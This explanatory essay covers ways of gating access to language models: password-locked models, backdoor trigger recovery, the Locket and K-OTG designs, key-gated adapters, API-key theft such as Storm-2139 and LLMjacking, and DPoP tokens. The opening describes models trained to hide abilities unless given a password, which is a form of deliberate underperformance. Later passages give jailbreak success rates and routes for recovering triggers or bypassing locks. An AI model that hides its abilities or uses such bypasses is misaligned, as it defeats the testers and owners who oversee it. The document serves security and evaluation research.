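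In Greenblatt and colleagues' programming test, a model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor code of a model with 1 billion weights unless its input included the password. This is silent degradation, but they used it to study whether safety testers could find a model's hidden abilities, not to sell access. So they tried to unlock the models without the password.

Someone with the model's files could often unlock it with very little data. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration usually restored most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked abilities on other kinds, including those locked with different passwords.

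An owner can avoid training by writing the password into the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's text, but this is less reliable. In one example from *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), the instructions allowed OpenAI's GPT-4o to reveal the topic of a symposium to anyone who gave the right access phrase. A user gave the phrase and said they believed it was correct, but GPT-4o still refused. Attackers can also write prompts that get a model to ignore such instructions.

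### Sharing a password and recovering it from the weights

A password-locked model unlocks for anyone who types the password, so a user can share access by texting the password to someone. The vendor could train the model to accept a different password for each customer so that leaks can be traced, but adding or cancelling a password would then require more training.

The password has to leave a trace in the weights, because the weights make the model respond to it. Researchers have studied such traces mainly in backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger phrase. A password lock works in much the same way, except that the owner installs it and the phrase brings out behaviour the owner wants.

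In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined backdoors that make a model switch to another language. They studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another, and compared the ten that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the output language in general. The reported overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43 correspond to three to six shared heads. The trigger was using heads that the model already used for its output language, so there was no separate trigger component to cut out. A trained-in password may well be just as entangled with the abilities it unlocks.

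The trigger itself may also be recoverable. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models tend to memorize the training examples that contain the trigger, and that the model's files can be enough to recover a working trigger. They built a scanner for people who download a model and want to check it for tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for checking open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

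A recovered phrase can work even if it isn't exact. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers.

The scanner's tests covered only models with up to 14 billion weights, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). On the harder of two tasks, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It may miss a trigger if the model has been trained to ignore inputs that nearly match it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) takes a different approach. It tries to make backdoored models aware of their own triggers, and tests this on five kinds of backdoor.

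These studies concern backdoors, so they don't show how often a scanner would find a commercial password. But putting the same password into every unlocked training example makes it easier for the model to memorize, so it would be prudent to assume that anyone with the model's files might recover it. A longer password is harder to guess, but the added length may do little to prevent recovery from a model that has memorized it.

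Someone with the files could fine-tune the model to unlock their own copy, but a recovered password would also unlock the vendor's hosted copy and every other customer's copy with the same lock.

### Locket: refusing what the customer hasn't bought

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) conclude in *LOCKET* that a gate for language models shouldn't rely on a secret inside the model. Their design, Locket, is for a company that hosts a chatbot and sells features such as mathematics or database queries separately. When a customer logs in, a program outside the model looks up what the customer has paid for and attaches adapters that make the model refuse everything else.

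Locket's adapters lock abilities, whereas Zeng and Lu's adapter unlocked one. The base model underneath can do everything. One adapter per feature is enough, while a company that trained a separate model for every combination of features would need 2^N − 1 models for N features, or 15 for four. (He and colleagues reject prompt filters for the same reason, though one filter per feature would seem to avoid the problem.)

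Two terms make up an adapter's training loss. The first keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to those of the original. The second trains it to refuse under pressure. For each question x about the locked feature, the program searches for a small change δ to the network's intermediate values that makes a useful answer most likely. It then adjusts the adapter to lower

refusal loss = −ln p(refusal | x, δ) − ln[1 − p(useful answer | x, δ)].

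The loss is small when the model still refuses under the worst change the search found. Training with this loss is meant to prepare the model for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal.

Each adapter pushes the model towards refusing, and when He and colleagues merged several by adding them together, the model refused everything, even questions about features that the customer had bought. They therefore limit the merged adapter's strength in each layer, measured by the spectral norm, which is the most that a set of weight changes can stretch any input. Suppose two adapters have strengths of 2.0 and 1.5 in some layer, and their sum has a strength of 3.2. The limit is the larger adapter's strength, 2.0, times a factor τ. If τ is 0.8, the limit is 1.6, so the program halves the merged changes. The best value of τ varied from 0.45 to 0.9, depending on the model and the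 features.

For comparison, He and colleagues built a password lock that refuses any prompt that lacks the password. The table shows scores out of 100 for a user not authorized to use the locked features. The scores for mathematics and general knowledge are accuracies, and the others measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, original | Mathematics locked: password | Mathematics locked: Locket | DeepSeek-7B-Math, original | Mathematics and queries locked: password | Mathematics and queries locked: Locket |
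|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Database queries | 88 | 1 | 92 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Summaries | 32 | 26 | 34 | 23 | 27 | 24 |
| General knowledge | 67 | 6 | 64 | 53 | 50 | 53 |

On Llama, locking mathematics with a password also nearly wiped out the model's ability to handle database queries and general knowledge. On DeepSeek, adding a second password lock largely undid the first. Locket had neither problem, but the comparison doesn't test passwords alone, because the password lock retrained the whole model while Locket left the base model unchanged. A password lock built as an adapter would have been a fairer comparison.

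Locket also resisted jailbreaks much better than the password lock. The strongest attackers tested could refine their prompts on a copy of the locked model. Across four kinds of attack, 12% to 97% of attempts got past the password lock, compared with at most 5% for Locket. He and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained no refusal words such as "sorry", so these figures don't measure how often the attacker got a correct answer.

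Locking more features made refusals less reliable, except that the model refused every question when all eight were locked. With six or seven locked, it still answered up to 12% of the questions correctly in some locked subjects.

He and colleagues say that Locket prevents customers from sharing credentials, because the model contains no password to extract or pass on. This moves the problem to the login, where they assume that the company can tell its customers apart. But anyone using a borrowed account or a stolen API key gets the features that come with it. The company can still close an account or change its features without retraining anything.

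None of this would help a vendor whose model runs on the hospital's own computer, where the technician could leave the adapters off.

### K-OTG: scrambling the hidden state

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) adds a scrambling step to a password lock. The model trains on every example twice, once with a key in front and the proper answer, and once with no key and a fixed "block" marker as the answer. There are three keys, one each for general questions, code and mathematics. The scrambling step acts on the hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes just before its last layer turns them into a score for every possible next token.

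The scramble reorders the numbers, reverses the signs of some of them, and then reflects the whole list as if in a mirror. Suppose the hidden state is just (2, 1), and the last layer uses the first number as the score for "benign" and the second as the score for "malignant". The model would write "benign". Swapping the numbers gives (1, 2), and reversing the first sign gives (−1, 2). A list of numbers v whose squares add up to 1 defines the mirror, and the reflection follows the rule

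h′ = h − 2(h · v)v.

With v = (0.6, 0.8), the product h · v is −1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1, so

h′ = (−1, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.2, 0.4).

Now the model would write "malignant". None of the three operations changes the length of the list, √5, and each can be undone. To restore the hidden state, the program first applies the same reflection again. This time h · v is −1, so the result is (−2.2, 0.4) + (1.2, 1.6) = (−1, 2). Reversing the first sign and swapping the numbers back then gives the original state, (2, 1).

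K-OTG uses three reflections to scramble a hidden state of thousands of numbers. By default, the server derives a new scramble for each request from a secret and a fresh random value. For authorized requests, Khan's formula applies only the inverse of the scramble. That would scramble an ordinary hidden state, so a working program must apply the scramble first. The tests support this reading, because the output for each of six prompts was identical with five different random values, as it should be if the two steps cancel exactly.

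But if they cancel, they have no effect for a user with the right key. They also have no effect for a user without a key, because in normal service the program returns the block marker without running the model. The scrambling matters during training and in some of the tests. In service, the protection comes from the program's check of the key and from what the model has learned about prompts with and without a key.

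Khan acknowledges that the design depends on nobody removing the scrambling step. Someone with the files could remove it and have something close to an ordinary password-locked model. The fresh random value doesn't prevent replay, because the server generates and uses it by itself, and the user sends the same key every time.

The tests were small, with about 20 examples per task. With the key, Llama 3.2 3B solved 66.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94.4% for the original model. These figures are consistent with 12 and 17 correct answers out of 18, a difference of five questions. Its summaries improved, presumably because of the extra training rather than the gate. The right key unlocked useful answers for 93% to 96% of prompts, and a key for another kind of task did so for 3% to 8%. K-OTG also slowed the model from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens a second.

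Khan reports that the model has a perplexity of 1.25 million without a key. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model that gave every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would score about 128,000. The locked model scores worse because it gives the block marker a high probability. We can infer little from this score about how hard the lock is to open.

### A special token for each organization

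*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses keys to protect private facts that a model has learned. Its system is also called LOCKET but is unrelated to the one by He and colleagues. If the hospital fine-tuned its language model on patients' letters, the model might later repeat names and dates from them. To control this, Shaaban and Elmahallawy train a revealing adapter on the original text and a defended adapter on a copy with the personal details masked. A request with the right key goes to the revealing adapter, and any other request goes to the defended one.

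Each key consists of 20 random letters and digits. The organization's private tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, treats the whole key as one special token. The public tokenizer doesn't contain it. Like every token, the key needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Ordinary embeddings come from training, but the program computes this one from the key:

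key → part of its MD5 hash → seed → random-number generator → embedding

MD5 is an old hash function. The seed is the generator's starting number, and the same seed always produces the same "random" list.

The user's software puts the key at the start of the prompt. The base model processes it, and a small network called the router uses the hidden state at that position to pick an adapter. The program then removes the key and generates the answer with the chosen adapter. Because the base model processes text from left to right, the hidden state at the first position can't depend on later text, so a jailbreak further down the prompt can't change the router's choice.

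Tests on Llama-3.2-1B supported this. The router chose the correct adapter for all 3,922 test prompts, which included jailbreaks, misspelled keys and genuine keys in the wrong place. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also put each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary at the front of the prompt, one at a time, and only the key made the router select the revealing adapter.

The leakage tests measure what an attacker can learn from the two adapters. In one test, the attacker takes a passage from a European human-rights case with a person's name missing, tries 50 candidate names, and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent.

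| Model | Right key | Wrong key or none |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6 | 7.5 |

The key matters, but attackers without it still did better than chance. In another test, the attacker had Llama-3.2-1B generate 15,000 passages and searched them for personal details from the training data. The passages contained 46 such details when the attacker used the right key and 3 with a wrong key.

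Masking did less to hide whether a particular document was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, attackers scored 0.689 with the right key and 0.628 without it. When false positives were limited to 1%, they identified slightly more of the training documents without the key (2.9%) than with it (1.8%). An adapter trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, lowered the overall score to 0.503.

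Another experiment used three keys to unlock three revealing adapters, one trained on court cases, one on restaurant and business reviews, and one on company emails. Each key helped an attacker only with its own collection. The attacker's accuracy was between 28.9% and 40.6% with the matching key, and at most 11.7% with another key or none. These keys resemble domain keys, but they control which learned information the model can use rather than which inputs it accepts.

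The owner can cancel a stolen or shared key by replacing its embedding and retraining the small router, without changing the base model or either adapter.

### Using the embedding without the key

Shaaban and Elmahallawy argue that someone who obtains the model's weights learns nothing about the key, because there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible keys and the hash can't feasibly be reversed to recover the string from the embedding. That is reasonable as a claim about the string, but the router's input is the hidden state that the model computes from the embedding. A thief who can feed the embedding directly into the model therefore gets the revealing adapter without knowing the key.

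The same thing happens with ordinary passwords. Some systems accept the hash of a password as proof of identity, so an attacker who steals the hash can log in with it. Security engineers call this "pass the hash".

The hash also limits the number of possible embeddings. Shaaban and Elmahallawy use only part of the MD5 hash and don't specify how much. If they used eight hexadecimal digits, there would be about 4.3 billion possible seeds for a given set of keys, however long the keys were. This limit could help someone who can supply embeddings but doesn't have the right one. It wouldn't help an outsider who can only type text, because the private tokenizer recognises only the registered string.

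A server that accepted token numbers instead of text would be even weaker. The key is one entry in a vocabulary of 128,259, so an outsider could try every number in turn, much as Shaaban and Elmahallawy did in their test. The key's 20 characters protect it only if the server always converts text to token numbers itself.

Their threat model excludes most of this, since it gives the attacker only text queries and no access to the adapters. Within those limits, the design looks sound against anyone without a key. If the weights leak, the thief is unlikely to bother with the embedding, because the revealing adapter is a separate file, about 23 megabytes for the smallest model, that the thief can attach to the base model without going through the router.

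## Access tokens for hosted models: theft, replay and revocation

A vendor can keep customers from accessing the weights, the adapters and the checking program by running the model on its own server. Suppose the hospital's vendor hosts the language model that helps doctors write reports, and the hospital's software sends requests to it over the internet. The credential is then an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to each request. A thief at the hospital has no model files to copy or edit, so the easiest way to get unauthorized access to the model is to use somebody else's token.

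### What the server checks

The server looks up the token in each request to identify the customer. It also checks that the token hasn't expired and that its scope (what it allows the customer to do) includes the requested model. If a check fails, the server returns an error without running the model.

The simplest access token is an API key. Cloudera's *Securing Models* (2020) describes a typical arrangement: the key identifies the user, and the user's role in a project determines what they may do. A key lasts a year unless the user or the administrator sets another period, and each program that calls the model can have its own key. An administrator revokes a key by deleting it, which can take up to five minutes to take effect. For a similar product, Domino Data Lab's *Model API security* recommends naming each token to keep track of who has it. Domino lets anyone with an editor's account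 see all of a model's tokens, so one stolen account could expose every customer's token.

The model's server can check a signed token without looking anything up. A separate server issues the token, which is a short message containing the customer's name and an expiry time, signed with a private key. The model's server checks the signature with the matching public key. A thief can't extend the expiry time, because any change makes the signature invalid. But the model's server has no list from which to delete the token, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires, unless the server checks with the issuer each time that the token is still active.

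### Keys that work for anyone

Engineers call an ordinary access token a bearer token because anyone who holds it can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out an internet standard meant to change this in OAuth, a widely used system for issuing access tokens.

Bearer tokens often leak through carelessness. According to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*, Truffle Security found about 12,000 working keys and passwords for many kinds of service in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Programmers had written them directly into the pages. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

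### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people, accusing them of using stolen keys to run a business on its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models for paying customers. It calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest account, though it contains only Microsoft's allegations.

An Azure key is 52 random letters and digits, so there are more than 10⁸⁰ possible keys and guessing one is infeasible. The group allegedly stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint does not establish how the group obtained all of them, but a Microsoft lawyer quoted by The Hacker News (2025) says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources.

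The group then allegedly offered other people a simple program for making images. A relay server attached stolen keys to users' requests and forwarded the requests to Microsoft. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The access check accepted the requests because the keys were genuine, and the models ran normally.

Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. Its service scans prompts and outputs for such content, looks for repeated violations and stores the material for up to 30 days for staff to review. The complaint doesn't explicitly attribute the discovery to this monitoring, but these requests differed from legitimate ones in their content. Three of the accused users allegedly got access without generating prohibited content, so a content filter alone wouldn't have exposed them.

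By February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint quotes Microsoft's advice that customers running real services should switch from API keys to its identity system or replace the keys regularly. API keys remained the default for most Azure services, so customers who never changed the setting relied on the weaker method.

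### A million-dollar bill in 2026

Using stolen access to run language models at the victim's expense is now common enough to have a name, LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that charges in some of these incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day.

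Jet Night resells access to advanced models. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), its unlimited plan costs about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription. A supplier with stolen API keys made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, and the victim was billed nearly $1 million. At that rate of almost $2 a call, a subscriber's $60 would pay for only about 30 calls. Google's researchers believe the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

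Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and cancelled their keys. Cancelling a key protects that victim, but the reseller can move on to another victim. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays *Financial Times* reporting, some sellers promise customers free replacement credentials if a provider blocks an account.

Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes another case, reported by the security company CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an attacker used a long-term key to enter a company's cloud account. The account's permissions didn't initially include the AI models, but the attacker was able to use the stolen identity to obtain temporary credentials and widen its own permissions. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before a rate limit restricted them.

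### Expiry, revocation and monitoring

Short lifetimes reduce the value of a stolen token. If a key lasts a year and leaks at a random moment, a thief can use it for six months on average unless someone notices. With a token that lasts an hour, the average is 30 minutes. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* quotes an identity specialist who recommends short-lived credentials for this reason. But at the rate in the Jet Night case, even 30 minutes would cost the victim about $60,000.

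In OAuth, the customer's software usually gets a new access token by sending the issuing server a longer-lived refresh token. A thief who steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens the same way. Giving access tokens a short lifetime therefore helps most when the thief has only the access token, for example from a log file.

Revocation is quicker than waiting for a token to expire, but somebody has to notice the theft first. If the vendor's system took the full five minutes that Cloudera allows, a thief working at the Jet Night rate could still run up about $10,000 in charges after the hospital reported the theft. Revoking a key also cuts off everyone else who shares it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a separate token for each application, with the fewest permissions it needs. If the hospital's radiology and billing programs have separate tokens, the vendor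 can cancel one without stopping the other. Cancelling one of AoD-IP's domain keys would probably mean replacing the files at every hospital.

Usage monitoring compares a customer's requests with its normal pattern. A hospital that makes 10,000 calls a month would take over four years to make half a million, so even a crude alarm would catch a theft on that scale. A hard limit is better still, because it takes effect before anyone has read the alarm. If the vendor capped the hospital at 1,000 requests a day, about three times its normal use, a thief could run up charges of at most about $2,000 a day at Jet Night's price of $2 a call.

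A patient thief who sends 50 requests a day would probably set off neither alarm. A researcher at the security company Sysdig said in IT Brew that attackers who don't automate heavy use might go unnoticed. Unlike AoD-IP's alert, though, these alarms reach the vendor or the customer who pays the bill.

### Proving possession of a private key

DPoP, the method in the standard by Fett and colleagues, makes a stolen token useless by itself. The hospital's software creates a public key and a matching private key, which it never sends to anyone. It signs its request for an access token with the private key. The issuing server stores a hash of the public key in the token or with the token's record, so the model's server can tell which key belongs to the token.

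From then on, every request needs the token and a new proof. A proof is a short signed message that contains

- a unique ID and the time of signing
- the type of request and the address it is going to
- a hash of the access token
- a nonce, if the server has asked for one.

A nonce is an unpredictable string that the server supplies. If the hospital sends its first request of the day without one, the server refuses the request and returns a nonce, N7. The hospital's software then creates and signs a new proof that includes N7, and tries again. The server checks the signature, confirms that the public key matches the token, and compares the address, the token's hash and the nonce with what it expects. It also checks that the proof's ID is not on its list of IDs already accepted. All the checks pass, so the server runs the model.

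Suppose a malicious program on the hospital's network has recorded that successful request, including the token. The table shows what happens when an attacker tries to use the recording. In the last row, the attacker has also stolen the private key.

| Request | ID | Nonce | Signed with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's successful request | p2 | N7 | Hospital's key | Model runs |
| Recording, resent five seconds later | p2 | N7 | Hospital's key | Refused, because p2 is on the list |
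| Recording, resent the next day | p2 | N7 | Hospital's key | Refused, because N7 has expired |
| Recording with the ID changed | p3 | N7 | No valid signature | Refused, because the message has changed |
| New request with the stolen token | p4 | N7 | Attacker's own key | Refused, because the key doesn't match the token |
| New request with the stolen token and private key | p5 | N8 | Hospital's key | Model runs |

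The attacker in the last row gets a new nonce, N8, the same way the hospital does, by sending a request and reading the reply. The attacker can then sign a fresh proof that is indistinguishable from one the hospital might have sent.

The list of IDs stops the immediate replay in the second row. The nonce alone would not stop the replay, because a DPoP server may accept the same nonce many times. Fett and colleagues don't require servers to keep such a list, because a service that runs on many machines may not be able to share one between them. Without a list, the recording would work until the nonce expired. A vendor could shorten that time by changing the nonce every few seconds, but more legitimate requests would then fail and have to be repeated.

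Nonces also prevent users from signing proofs in advance, because nobody can predict a future nonce. Without nonces, a radiologist could have the hospital's computer sign proofs with future dates, then use them at home along with the access token. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to avoid the bank's audit controls.

### What a signed request leaves open

The proof covers the address of a request but not its content. Someone who intercepted the hospital's request before it reached the server could replace the doctor's text with their own, and the unused proof would still be valid. Fett and colleagues therefore require an encrypted connection, which normally prevents anyone on the network from reading or changing a request. Their standard also allows extra information in the proof, so a vendor could include a hash of the text.

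Keeping the private key in a security chip stops a thief from copying it, but a malicious program on the hospital's computer could still use the chip to sign requests. The attacker could then use the model for as long as the computer stayed online.

DPoP would probably have helped against thieves who found tokens on public web pages, unless the programmers had published the private keys too. It would have helped less against CrowdStrike's attacker, who controlled a cloud account and might have been able to register a new key. Help Net Security also describes a fake sign-up page that tricked visitors into pasting data containing an active access token, which let the attackers bypass passwords and second-factor checks. If DPoP had protected that token, the attackers couldn't have used it without the private key.

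A strong login alone doesn't give the same protection. OpenAI runs a programme that gives security specialists access to its most capable cyber models, and in April 2026 it told members to switch to passkeys or physical security keys, IT Brew reports. Both prove at login that the user has a private key. If the service then issues a bearer token for the rest of the session, a thief can still steal it.

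### Models that run offline

All these defences rely on a server that customers can't alter. A program on the hospital's own computer can also verify a token's signature offline, because it needs only the public key. But the technician could edit that program, so a trusted component, such as a protected chip, has to run the checks and withhold the weights until they pass.

The table shows which parts of a server's work such a component could take over.

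| Defence | What the live server provides | What a local component could do |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A reliable clock | Keep its own clock, which the technician can't set back |
| Usage limit | A count of requests | Count predictions and stop at a fixed number |
| Usage monitoring | Reports to the vendor | Keep a log for a later inspection |
| Replay protection | Nonces and a list of used IDs | Issue nonces and keep the list itself |
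| Revocation | Current information about cancelled tokens | Nothing, until someone brings it an update |

The clock, the count and the list all need memory that the technician can't restore from a backup. Otherwise, the technician could copy the component's records in the morning and restore them in the evening, and the component would accept the day's recorded requests again.

Replay protection works well locally because the component only needs a record of what it has already received. But the decision to revoke a token is made elsewhere, and the vendor can't notify an offline machine that a token has leaked.

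The vendor can limit the delay by issuing signed licences that last, say, 30 days. The component would run the model until the licence expired, then wait for a new one, which a technician could bring on a memory stick. A leaked token would work for at most another 30 days. A shorter licence would reduce that time, but a late renewal would then be more likely to leave the hospital without its classifier.
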